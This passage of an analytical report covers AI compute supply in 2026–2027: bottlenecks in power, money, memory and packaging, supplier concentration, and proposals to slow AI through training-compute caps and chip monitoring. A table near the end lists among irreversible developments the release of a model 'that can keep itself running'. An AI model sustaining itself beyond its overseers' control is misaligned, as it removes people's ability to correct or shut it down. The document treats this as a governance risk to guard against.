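| *M* | Parameters used for each token | 200 billion | assumption |
| *w* | Tokens an agent writes per second | 50 | assumption |
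| *r* | New tokens it reads for each one it writes | 10 | assumption |

Each agent needs 2.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the campus can run about two million of them. In an hour, one agent would use as much compute as about 8,000 chatbot replies. At Nscale's price, running one agent continuously would cost about $8,000 a year, or 90 cents an hour.

The chips must also hold a record of what each agent has read. If that takes 10 gigabytes per agent and one copy of the model takes 2 terabytes, each rack has enough high-bandwidth memory for about 1,900 agents, or 6.7 million across the campus. Processing speed is therefore the tighter limit, though memory could become the tighter one if agents had much longer records.

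The result could easily be wrong by a factor of five. The campus could run ten million agents if the model used 40 billion parameters per token, but only half a million if it used 400 billion and the chips achieved only 5 per cent of their peak. Agents also spend time waiting for other programs to finish, so the campus could have more tasks open than these figures suggest.

### What a cloud owner can do to a tenant

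A cloud company can decline a new customer or refuse to renew a contract. American competition law generally lets a company choose whom it deals with, with narrow exceptions. When Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, Parler sued under contract and competition law, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. European law can force a dominant company to supply a rival, but normally only if the rival cannot do without the input and the refusal would eliminate competition. An AI laboratory would find that hard to show while several cloud companies rent out accelerators.

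The owner can also put its own work first. In January 2026 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that its Azure cloud would have grown by more than 40 per cent if it had received all the GPUs installed in the previous two quarters. Azure grew by 39 per cent because Microsoft kept some for its own products and research. Tenants with reserved capacity have a claim to those chips, but tenants that rent by the hour find none available.

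Cloud contracts usually let the provider suspend a customer that breaks the provider's rules or doesn't pay. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX goes further by letting either side end it from early 2027 on 90 days' notice, without proving a breach.

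Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX, which competes with it through xAI. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. That is more than a third of the $103 billion a year that Tom's Hardware estimates for Anthropic's five largest deals. If SpaceX wanted the chips back, Anthropic would have three months to replace capacity that it normally orders 12 to 18 months ahead. SpaceX has a strong reason not to take them back while it would be hard to find another customer at the same price.

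Regulators have paid more attention to how these partnerships restrict the laboratories. A January 2025 report by the US Federal Trade Commission found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had obtained consultation and exclusivity rights in their deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, which also promised to spend much of the investment on their investors' clouds. Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has given customers the right to switch clouds with at most two months' notice, but this helps little if no other cloud has spare chips.

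### Universities, smaller firms and poorer countries

Smaller firms mostly rent GPUs by the hour or pay for each use of somebody else's model. Epoch AI assumes a rate of about $2 an hour for an H100 in 2025, so a server with eight of them would cost about $11,500 a month, or about $15,000 after a 30 per cent price rise. A start-up may be able to afford that but still lose the capacity to a buyer who can commit for years. According to The Indian Express, Erik Bernhardsson, whose company Modal sells computing power, said Anthropic was "gobbling up a lot of the capacity".

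Universities rely more on public programmes, where committees judge written proposals. The US National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource pilot in 2024, partly with computing time that companies donated. The EU's AI Factories offer start-ups and small firms free time on public supercomputers. Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. This capacity is generous for academic work but less than half a per cent of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

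Many governments also support national data centres, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". These projects provided 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, but the main buyers were in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and companies own most of the hardware. In 2025, Oxford University researchers found AI data centres in only 32 countries. Researchers elsewhere have to rent compute from abroad, usually in dollars and under another country's laws.

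India's government has instead tried to lower the price by paying part of the bill when researchers and start-ups rent from a pool of about 38,000 GPUs owned by private companies. This brings the price to about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. In 2025, Cassava Technologies announced plans for 12,000 Nvidia GPUs across five African countries. The one-gigawatt campus would have more than 20 times as many GPUs, and they would be newer.

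## Working out which input limits the total

Everyone who wants to build something like the one-gigawatt campus is competing for the same money, chips, memory and electricity. A scarcity test identifies which of these will run out first, because that input limits how much compute the world can add. A concentration test measures how few parties could withhold an input. The results can differ. Electricity can be scarce even though many utilities sell it, while ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines but may be making enough of them.

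### One year's supply in gigawatts

Nobody can compare a trillion dollars with two million wafers until both are in the same unit. The scarcity test therefore divides a year's supply of each input by the amount that one gigawatt of facility power needs:

capacity added = min(*S*₁/*n*₁, *S*₂/*n*₂, …)

where *S* is the supply of an input and *n* is the amount needed per gigawatt. The smallest result is the limit, since every campus needs all the inputs. These are rough worldwide estimates for 2027:

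| Input | Supply in 2027 | Needed per gigawatt | Gigawatts it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, from the grid or on site | 6–22 gigawatts in the United States, scaled up to the world | 1 gigawatt | 8–31 |
| Money | $1.0–1.3 trillion | $30–47.3 billion | 21–43 |
| TSMC's advanced packaging | about 2 million wafers | 25,000–50,000 wafers | 40–80 |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 2,700–7,600 petabytes | 74 petabytes | 37–103 |

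The money row's low figure is what markets expect the largest American cloud companies to spend, and its high figure is Nvidia's forecast. Some of the cloud companies' spending will go on warehouses and ordinary servers, but neoclouds, governments and Chinese companies will also spend on AI. The estimate assumes that the non-AI spending it includes roughly equals the AI spending it leaves out. In May 2026 Epoch AI already put AI capex at close to $1 trillion a year.

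Two million packaging wafers would carry about 20.6 million accelerators. These would fill 80 gigawatts of data centres if they all used as much power as Nvidia's Rubin, or 40 gigawatts if they used half as much on average. Other packagers would add about a sixth to either figure.

For memory, Epoch AI estimates that the HBM available for accelerators shipped in 2025 was worth about $31.6 billion. At Bernstein's older price of $16.60 a gigabyte, that is 1,900 petabytes. The low figure for 2027 assumes that HBM supply grows 20 per cent a year, roughly what Micron expects for its memory overall. The high figure assumes that supply doubles each year, as the HBM market's value nearly did in 2025.

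The power row has the weakest evidence, because nobody publishes how many gigawatts the world's grids could connect in 2027. Akimitsu cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's projection that data centres' share of American electricity will rise from 4.4 per cent in 2023 to between 6.7 and 12 per cent in 2028. That implies 4 to 12 gigawatts of new data centres a year, if they run at 70 per cent of capacity. Thomas's forecast for on-site plants adds 2 to 10 gigawatts in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so the world figure in the table is the American total divided by 0.72.

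The high power figure is generous, since the laboratory's projection may already include some of the on-site plants. Other forecasts fall within the range. Akimitsu also cites the International Energy Agency, which expects data centres' worldwide electricity use to roughly double to 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, implying growth of about 13 gigawatts a year. Gillett reports a projection that AI will need 100 gigawatts worldwide in 2030 if it keeps growing at its 2025 rate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the chips sold by early 2026 at more than 10 gigawatts, or about 21 to 24 with the rest of the data centre included. Reaching 100 gigawatts by 2030 would therefore mean adding about 15 a year.

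On these figures, power is the most likely limit in 2027, followed by money.

### What would change the answer

The ranges for power and money overlap between 21 and 31 gigawatts. The middle of the money range is 32 gigawatts, and there would be enough power for that if the United States could supply 23 gigawatts of new data centres in a year. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute* reports that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thinks American power can grow by nearly that much, 20 gigawatts a year. This is a weak source because it is a machine-written summary of an interview with him.

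A fall in investors' confidence would have the opposite effect. If spending were $700 billion, about what the four largest companies are spending this year, it would pay for 15 to 23 gigawatts, and money could easily be the limit.

The packaging estimate depends heavily on how much power the average accelerator uses. If it used a quarter of Rubin's power, 20.6 million accelerators would need only 20 gigawatts, and packaging would be about as scarce as electricity. The spending and chip forecasts also conflict. Even at half of Rubin's power, the 26 million accelerators in DIGITIMES's forecast, reported by 聯合新聞網, would need data centres costing $1.5–2.4 trillion, more than even Nvidia expects its largest customers to spend. Either the average accelerator uses much less power than that or some of those orders will never result in running chips.

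The table leaves out the wafers for processors because estimates of how many a gigawatt needs differ widely. Kandek (2026), in notes on the Patel interview, gives about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres and 6,000 at 5 nanometres per gigawatt. If one wafer yielded processors for 20 Rubin GPUs, a gigawatt would need only 12,800. Epoch AI puts the supply of advanced wafers for chips shipped in 2025 at 3.2 to 3.5 million, most of them for phones, PCs and other products. If AI took half of that supply, it would have enough for about 130 gigawatts at the lower estimate but only 27 at Kandek's. Processor wafers could therefore also be the limit.

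Another way to find the limit is to look for whichever input is idle. Finished chips stay in warehouses when power is short, as Satya Nadella warned in 2025 could happen to Microsoft, and powered halls stay empty when chips are short. High GPU rental prices don't show which input is short, because any shortage of running compute raises them. Microsoft's budget cut in October, which it blamed on other firms delivering cloud capacity late, suggests a shortage of finished sites. Customers' deposits for memory suggest they are worried about chips as well.

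### Analyses that name a different limit

Gillett's case for the grid as the main limit broadly fits the table for 2027, although the table also counts on-site power. A Stanford course page also identifies energy as the limit, but its method is poor. It compares annual growth rates of 45 per cent for chip production, 28 per cent for memory bandwidth and 15 per cent for energy capacity, and treats the slowest-growing input as the limit. But a slow-growing input isn't a limit while it is plentiful. If the grid could supply 30 gigawatts a year and chipmakers only enough chips to use 10, chips would remain the limit for almost five years at the page's growth rates.

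Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) covers only the parts of a chip. It identifies packaging as the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, and memory since then. Epoch AI expects memory to remain the main bottleneck through 2027 and processor wafers to become a more serious problem over the next few years.

Its evidence is that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of the advanced processor wafers. A chip designer that needs more processor wafers can outbid a phone maker for them. Hardly anybody outside AI buys HBM, so a designer that needs more of it has to wait for new factories.

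That is a good reason to think processor wafers were easier to get, but it doesn't show whether packaging or memory was scarcer. The four companies' share of HBM rose partly because new export controls in December 2024 closed off the Chinese market. Samsung alone had shipped an estimated seven million stacks to China that month. Losing a large customer would raise the other buyers' share even if supply became no tighter. Buyers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the EUV machines in them, which is stronger evidence that memory was scarce.

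Patel named processors, memory and power as the three big bottlenecks in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dylan Patel*, a March 2026 interview. According to the machine-written summary, he predicted that processors and memory will be the limit by 2030, and that power will not be a problem in the United States. This conflicts with Gillett's view. They would probably agree that gas turbines and engines can generate the electricity, but Patel seems to expect fewer delays in getting it to the chips. Texas's pause on grid connections and the local votes in November, both after the interview, make his view harder to defend.

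A panel of neocloud executives argued that finance is the limiting input, The Information reported. McKinsey projects that data-centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030 and that the total investment required could approach $7 trillion. But in April, *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that AI laboratories were worried they had spent too little. Some had underestimated demand, and others had failed to secure energy, chips or data-centre leases in time. In August, Epoch AI judged from Anthropic's borrowing that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit.

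Money is closer to being the limit than it was in the spring. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capex at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Results for the first four support this projection, with their combined capex exceeding operating cash flow by about $27 billion. They can, however, borrow the difference.

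### Checking a forecast from 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined four constraints on training runs: power, chip manufacturing, data, and latency (the delay in moving data between chips). It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4 used in 2025. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach that size in spring 2029. But chip supply is growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. If training runs could grow only as fast as chip sales, they would not reach 2 × 10²⁹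 operations until early 2032.

The 2030 forecast therefore depends on the largest runs taking a growing share of the world's compute. That share could grow for several years, since the leading laboratories use well under half of the total. The physical requirement also looks manageable. A one-gigawatt campus of Rubin GPUs at 40 per cent of peak speed would need three and a half years for a run of the forecast size, so ten campuses could finish it in about four months. Even at the bottom of the range in the table, the world would add those ten gigawatts in about 15 months.

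Long construction times could still cause delays. Epoch AI has argued that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between deciding to build a data centre and opening it. Meta, for example, doesn't expect to complete its Hyperion site, which will exceed 1.5 gigawatts, until late 2029 or 2030, four or five years after starting. So a company planning a training run for 2030 has to commit much of the money now.

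Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 follow-up, again forecast continued growth. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons the pace might change. All of these were visible by the end of 2026 but had not yet produced a clear fall in chip sales. The 2024 forecast remains plausible, though there is less room for delay than fivefold annual growth suggests.

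### Why the limit moves

When an input is known to be scarce, companies rush to make more of it. According to figures used by Epoch AI, TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. The total then grows only until another input limits it. If there were enough power for 20 gigawatts of compute and enough money for 32, doubling the power would add only 12 gigawatts, because money would then be the limit.

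Inputs also take different lengths of time to expand. A packaging line can open in a year or two, while a major power line may take much longer, so electricity can become the limit even if work on both starts at the same time. New chips change the requirements too. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, while the record for power doubles every ten. These rates imply that the largest sites get about 40 per cent more compute from each watt every year. This eases a power shortage, but not a memory shortage if each new chip also needs more memory.

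The limit also depends on what the compute is for. In Epoch AI's chip data, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured only in operations grew 2.6-fold. Agents benefit from faster memory and faster links between chips, which a count of operations doesn't include. An input that limits training may therefore matter less to a company that mostly runs agents.

The limiting input in China differs from that in the United States, where it also varies by region and company. Epoch AI concluded in September that export controls restrict Huawei's most important ways of expanding. Chinese companies would therefore probably gain more from extra HBM than from extra electricity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. In the United States, a developer in Texas may be waiting for the state to end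 its pause, and one in PJM's region faces a shortage of power stations. Money can limit CoreWeave, whose bonds yield 18 per cent, while Microsoft has cash to spare but lacks finished buildings.

### Who says what the bottleneck is

Many people who describe the bottleneck sell something that would relieve it. Gillett quotes Jensen Huang as saying that "every data center in the future will be power-limited". A customer who believes this has a reason to buy the chip that does the most work per watt, and Huang wants to sell Nvidia's newest chip on that basis. The neocloud executives who called capital the bottleneck wanted more of it from investors. Memory makers warn of shortages while negotiating five-year contracts. Any of them may still be right, since they see their own markets more closely than outsiders do.

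A claim deserves more weight when making it could hurt the speaker. In July, C.C. Wei admitted that TSMC's packaging was holding back its customers, which gave them a reason to try Intel. But the admission also helped to justify higher prices, so it wasn't entirely against TSMC's interests. Early payments by buyers, such as the deposits at Micron, are stronger evidence of a shortage.

### Measuring who could withhold an input

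Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ *s*ᵢ²

Here *s*ᵢ is each participant's share as a fraction of the market. The index is 10,000 when one participant has the whole market and close to zero when thousands have tiny shares. Squaring gives large participants much more weight than small ones.

HBM makes a good example. Suppose SK Hynix has 57 per cent of the market, and the other two makers have 22 and 21 per cent. The index is

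10,000 × (0.57² + 0.22² + 0.21²) = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would have the same index, in this case about 2.4. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

Akimitsu calculated or collected the index for many layers of the AI supply chain:

| Input | Largest share | Whose share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal holders |
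|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% for the top three | companies | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| HBM | about 57% | companies | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% | companies | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% | countries | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography | 100% | companies | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Concentration generally rises from cloud services back to machines and raw materials. Akimitsu argues that public debate has focused on AI developers, the least concentrated part of the chain, and that antitrust authorities can't reach the most concentrated parts because these are in foreign or state hands. Antitrust authorities can't create a competitor to ASML, but Akimitsu's claim about their reach is too strong for memory. In 2005 Samsung and the company now called SK Hynix pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices and paid large fines.

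### Problems with the index

The table mixes companies with countries, which greatly changes the results. China produces 99 per cent of primary gallium, but it isn't one firm. If ten equal Chinese companies shared that output, the index by company would be about 980, lower than the cloud's. The country figure is right for an export ban, because Beijing could stop all ten companies at once, but judging whether one of them could raise its price would require the company figure.

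The reverse happens with the cloud, where the three largest providers are all American, so an index by country would be at least 3,969. Akimitsu recognises this problem and shows it for AI developers, whose index is about 500 by company but more than 5,000 by country. The main ranking still puts company and country figures on one scale, so part of the rise towards raw materials comes from switching from companies to countries.

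Some of the figures are proxies. The cloud index uses revenue from all cloud services because no official source counts who owns the accelerators. As a rough check, Epoch AI estimates that Google has about 25 per cent of the compute and four other hyperscalers together have 46 per cent. If those four had equal shares, the five companies alone would give an index of about 1,150, and unequal shares would raise it. Cloud revenue therefore seems to be a reasonable proxy here.

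Other figures are dated. Akimitsu describes the supply-chain shares as 2025 figures, but the claim that Taiwan makes 92 per cent of the most advanced chips comes from a study published in 2021, before TSMC's Arizona factory opened. For packaging, DIGITIMES's newer forecast gives TSMC 85.8 per cent of the accelerators shipped in 2027. Squaring that share gives an index of 7,362, about 9 per cent lower than the earlier figure. SK Hynix's share of HBM may also have fallen. If it were 48 per cent and the other two makers had equal shares, the index would be 3,656. With these corrections, HBM and packaging would both still be far above the 1,800 threshold.

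### Electricity has no useful score

Akimitsu doesn't give an index for electricity, and any score would depend almost entirely on the area measured. If 100 equal utilities supplied the country, the national index would be 100, but the index within one utility's territory would be 10,000. Both figures would be correct, because a developer can approach many utilities before choosing a site but has only one after buying the land.

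Market share also leaves out people who sell no electricity, so neither a governor nor a county board would appear in Akimitsu's table. Yet Texas governor Greg Abbott's order held up 17 projects in the state with a planned peak of 6.6 gigawatts. For decisions like this, it is more useful to ask how much planned capacity one official can stop, for how long, and whether the developer can go elsewhere. By that measure, a Texas governor has much more power over compute than a county board.

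Power is probably the scarcest input in 2027, but no single body controls the world's supply. The supply of EUV machines and gallium is the most concentrated, though there is little sign that either will limit total compute that year. HBM and packaging are scarce enough to matter and come from very few suppliers, who therefore have unusual influence over who gets compute.

How quickly a refusal takes effect also varies. A utility that refuses to switch on a finished campus stops it that day. Epoch AI estimates that packaging happens about eight weeks before an accelerator ships, and fabrication of its processors about 16 weeks before. A refusal at those stages would reduce deliveries within a few months, once any finished stock had run out. A refusal by ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, would take much longer to have an effect. Kandek estimates that about 300 of these machines are already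 in use and that each gigawatt of annual output requires roughly 3.5. If ASML sold no more, the existing machines could still make the chips for up to 86 gigawatts a year, provided they made nothing else and somebody could keep them running.

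## Limiting compute on purpose to slow AI

Shortages of power, memory and money already slow AI, but nobody imposed them for that purpose and nobody can end them at will. A brake is a limit that somebody can apply, hold and release. The memory shortage isn't a brake, because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could make it worse immediately but couldn't end it for years.

### Who could apply a brake

| Who | Could they act alone? | Delay before it affects running compute | Legal right | Motive to slow AI |
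|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | no, because others can lend instead | a year or more | each may refuse, but an agreement among them could break competition law | little, since they want returns |
| A utility | only in its own territory | none for a site waiting to be switched on | limited by its duty to serve customers | little, since it sells electricity |
| TSMC | nearly, outside China | about four months | may decline new orders but has contracts to honour | none |
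| ASML | yes, for EUV machines | years | may decline new orders but has contracts to honour | none |
| A US state | only in its own territory | none for a site waiting to be switched on | yes, within limits set by courts and legislators | mostly bills, water and noise |
| The US government | over American sites and most chip exports | days to months | clear for exports, doubtful for use at home | divided |

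Of all private companies, TSMC comes closest to being able to slow AI on its own. If it started no more wafers for accelerators, nearly all new American-designed accelerators would stop arriving about four months later. TSMC would have to break contracts and turn away its most eager customers, and Taiwan's government would almost certainly intervene. A long refusal would also give other governments a reason to pay Samsung and Intel to replace it. If TSMC changed its mind, supply would take another four months to resume, because new wafers need that long to become accelerators.

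Limiting compute on purpose would be expensive for anyone. The world could power an estimated 8 to 31 gigawatts of new sites in 2027. At $10–12 billion in annual rent per gigawatt, leaving them all switched off for a year would forgo roughly $80–370 billion. No company has a reason to accept its share of that loss while its competitors carry on. If the companies agreed to stop together, they might break competition law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

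Therefore, only governments could realistically slow AI for long. The US government has already imposed and lifted restrictions, though on finished models rather than compute. Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of service for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models.

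*How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the government could make American companies slow down today with hardly any preparation. The argument is more convincing on engineering than on law. An agency has only the powers Congress has given it, and no American statute explicitly covers how a company divides its compute or how large a training run may be. Officials would have to stretch an existing law and defend that reading in court, or wait for Congress to pass a new one.

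### If new chips stopped today

Most of the chokepoints in the supply chain control the flow of new accelerators. They don't control the stock that companies already own.

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If the stock has since grown 2.5-fold, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for quarterly sales, it is now about 50 million. Suppose that deliveries stop today and that every chip works for exactly *L* years. After *t* years, the share of the stock still working is about

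1 − 2.5^−(*L* − *t*)

because, at that rate of growth, owners bought a share of 1 − 2.5^−*a* within the last *a* years.

| Years after the stop | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 5 years | Chips last 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 million | 49 million | 50 million |
| 2 | 30 million | 47 million | 49 million |
| 3 | 0 | 42 million | 49 million |
| 4 | 0 | 30 million | 47 million |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 42 million |

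The stock shrinks slowly at first because most of it is new. If chips last five years, the world would still have more compute four years after the stop than it had at the end of 2025. In practice, chips fail at different ages, and owners would take better care of them if they couldn't replace them. The high rents that Nvidia's old Hopper chips still earn suggest the longer lifetimes are more realistic.

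A one-year stop in chip deliveries would leave the world with about 40 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had, since another year at the present rate would take the stock to 125 million H100-equivalents. If the stop applied to new wafers at TSMC instead of to deliveries, chips already in production would still add about 16 million H100-equivalents over the next 16 weeks.

The stop also would not prevent anyone from training a new model. One hundredth of the stock, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about two weeks. A government that wanted to stop such runs would have to control how companies use the chips they already have.

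### A cap on training compute

The most detailed plan for slowing AI by limiting compute comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would hold until developers know how to safely build artificial superintelligence (AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task), which could take decades.

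| Operations used in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | forbidden |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | needs approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | free |

Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the upper limit allows, and training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much. People could keep using such models, but developers couldn't train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, so they set the limit low.

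To enforce the cap, governments would first have to find the chips, using a combination of sales records, power consumption, intelligence and inspections. They could also require new chips to verify their location. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored data centre. This is much stricter than the November export rule, which allows up to 757 H100s for Chinese tenants. By the same measure of speed, two Rubin GPUs would exceed the limit. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of peak would need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the limit on unmonitored chips would help enforce the cap on training.

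Inspectors would also track new chips from the factories onwards, which is practical because so few factories make them. In the monitored data centres, they would check whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. At first they would need physical access to the machines. Engineers might later build tamper-resistant monitors into the chips, which would allow the chips to be put to more uses with fewer inspections.

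The United States and China would inspect each other. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a colleague of Scher's, cites the START treaties as a precedent, since Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive checks on nuclear sites despite deep distrust. If states didn't trust the monitors, they could as a last resort switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would then also lose the use of existing AI.

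Governments could adjust a cap more easily than a factory closure. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof argues for caps that rise at a chosen rate, or taxes that officials can vary, because nobody can time a complete pause precisely. Scher and colleagues would likewise let the coalition change its thresholds.

### Why training is easier to restrain than use

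Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A site with 100,000 GPUs is hard to hide from inspectors. To control everyone who might run the finished model, inspectors would have to watch every small group of chips that could run it.

A finished model is also easy to copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Training normally leaves many copies on different machines, and a developer who deleted them all would have no way to prove it to another country. Barnett therefore thinks it would be far easier to avoid training a dangerous model than to contain one. He counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself or do enough AI research to help create one that could.

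This difference could shrink. Some models already give better answers when they do more computation per question, so a dangerous use might need a large site. Inspectors would then spot it more easily, but they would have to monitor use as well as training.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI, and judges how easily anyone could reverse them:

| Reversing it would be | Developments |
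|---|---|
| Almost impossible | more efficient training methods; new kinds of AI that need far less compute; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing one that can keep itself running |
| Difficult | chips too widely scattered to find; new factories nobody tracks; training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research; dependence on AI; a less cooperative world |
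| Possible | loss of trust in chip monitors; AI companies' political influence; states that refuse inspection; weak enforcement |

These are one researcher's judgements, and he works for an organisation that wants the option used. His argument for the first category is still persuasive, because nobody can make a published method secret again. He warns that governments may not notice when they have waited too long, and recommends cheap steps now, such as tracking chips and developing monitors for them.

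### What people asked for in 2026

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The letter's request doesn't mention limiting compute either, though that could be one of the tools.

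| Proposal | What it would limit |
|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | nothing yet; it asks for tools |
| AI Futures Project, August | how AI companies divide their compute |
| Dario Amodei, September | how fast companies improve their models |
| Dario Amodei, November | models that pass set levels of ability without matching safety work, and their use in building successors |
| OpenAI's leaders, November | how far AI may surpass people |
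| Bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | "superintelligent" AI, with a permanent ban |

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was the most prominent of these advocates. In September he wrote that even one or two extra years before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for safety research. His follow-up essay of 30 November proposes a five-part law that includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors. But Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would rather block models at certain levels of ability than cap compute.

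A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) covers the bill and reports Casar's view that slowing down is not enough.

Only the AI Futures Project's proposal is clearly about compute. It would require each leading company to use at least, for example, 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose results it publishes. That would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. At Anthropic, where users accounted for at most 34 per cent of compute costs in the first half of 2026, the rule would roughly double their share. If most of the rest went to improving models, the rule would cut the compute for that work to about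 a tenth. Requiring 100 per cent for customers would amount to a pause. In every version, the owners would keep all their chips and could still earn money from them.

Anthropic has also slowed itself a little. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports. It will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on more capable ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects with the AI Futures Project's own model:

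| Measure | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days, for dangerous abilities in general |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | about 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and the model rests on its makers' guesses about how quickly AI will speed up AI research. But the six-week delay probably matters less than it sounds, since Anthropic's other research continues. Outsiders also can't check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one.

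The US government has not adopted a general slowdown. President Trump rejected one after Amodei's first essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The White House has instead promoted a voluntary accord on safety controls and agreed on a hotline with China for AI incidents. US export controls do limit compute, but to hold back China, not to slow AI everywhere. Amodei supports those controls. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi lists three bills on chips and related technology that Amodei backs, including the Chip Security Act.

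### Would better methods defeat a cap?

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs *C* operations today, the cap is *K* and the factor is *a*, the model will fit under the cap after

*T* = ln(*C* / *K*) / ln *a*

years. With a cap of 10²⁴ operations, the results are very different at the two ends of the range:

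| Model | At 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| As able as Grok 4 | 5.7 years | 1.5 years |
| One that would need 100 times as much compute as Grok 4 | 9.8 years | 2.6 years |

At the fast end of the range, a cap would delay AI by little more than the one or two years that Amodei wants. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Barnett accepts that controlling compute would probably no longer work if one consumer GPU could train a dangerous model.

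However, progress would probably slow under a cap. Researchers made these gains while their compute was growing quickly, and they need large experiments to learn which ideas work at scale. Scher and colleagues also propose restricting research on more capable AI. Few people can do such research today, which makes a secret programme harder to staff. But checking what scientists think about is much more intrusive than counting chips, and the restrictions would have little effect if AI systems could do the research themselves.

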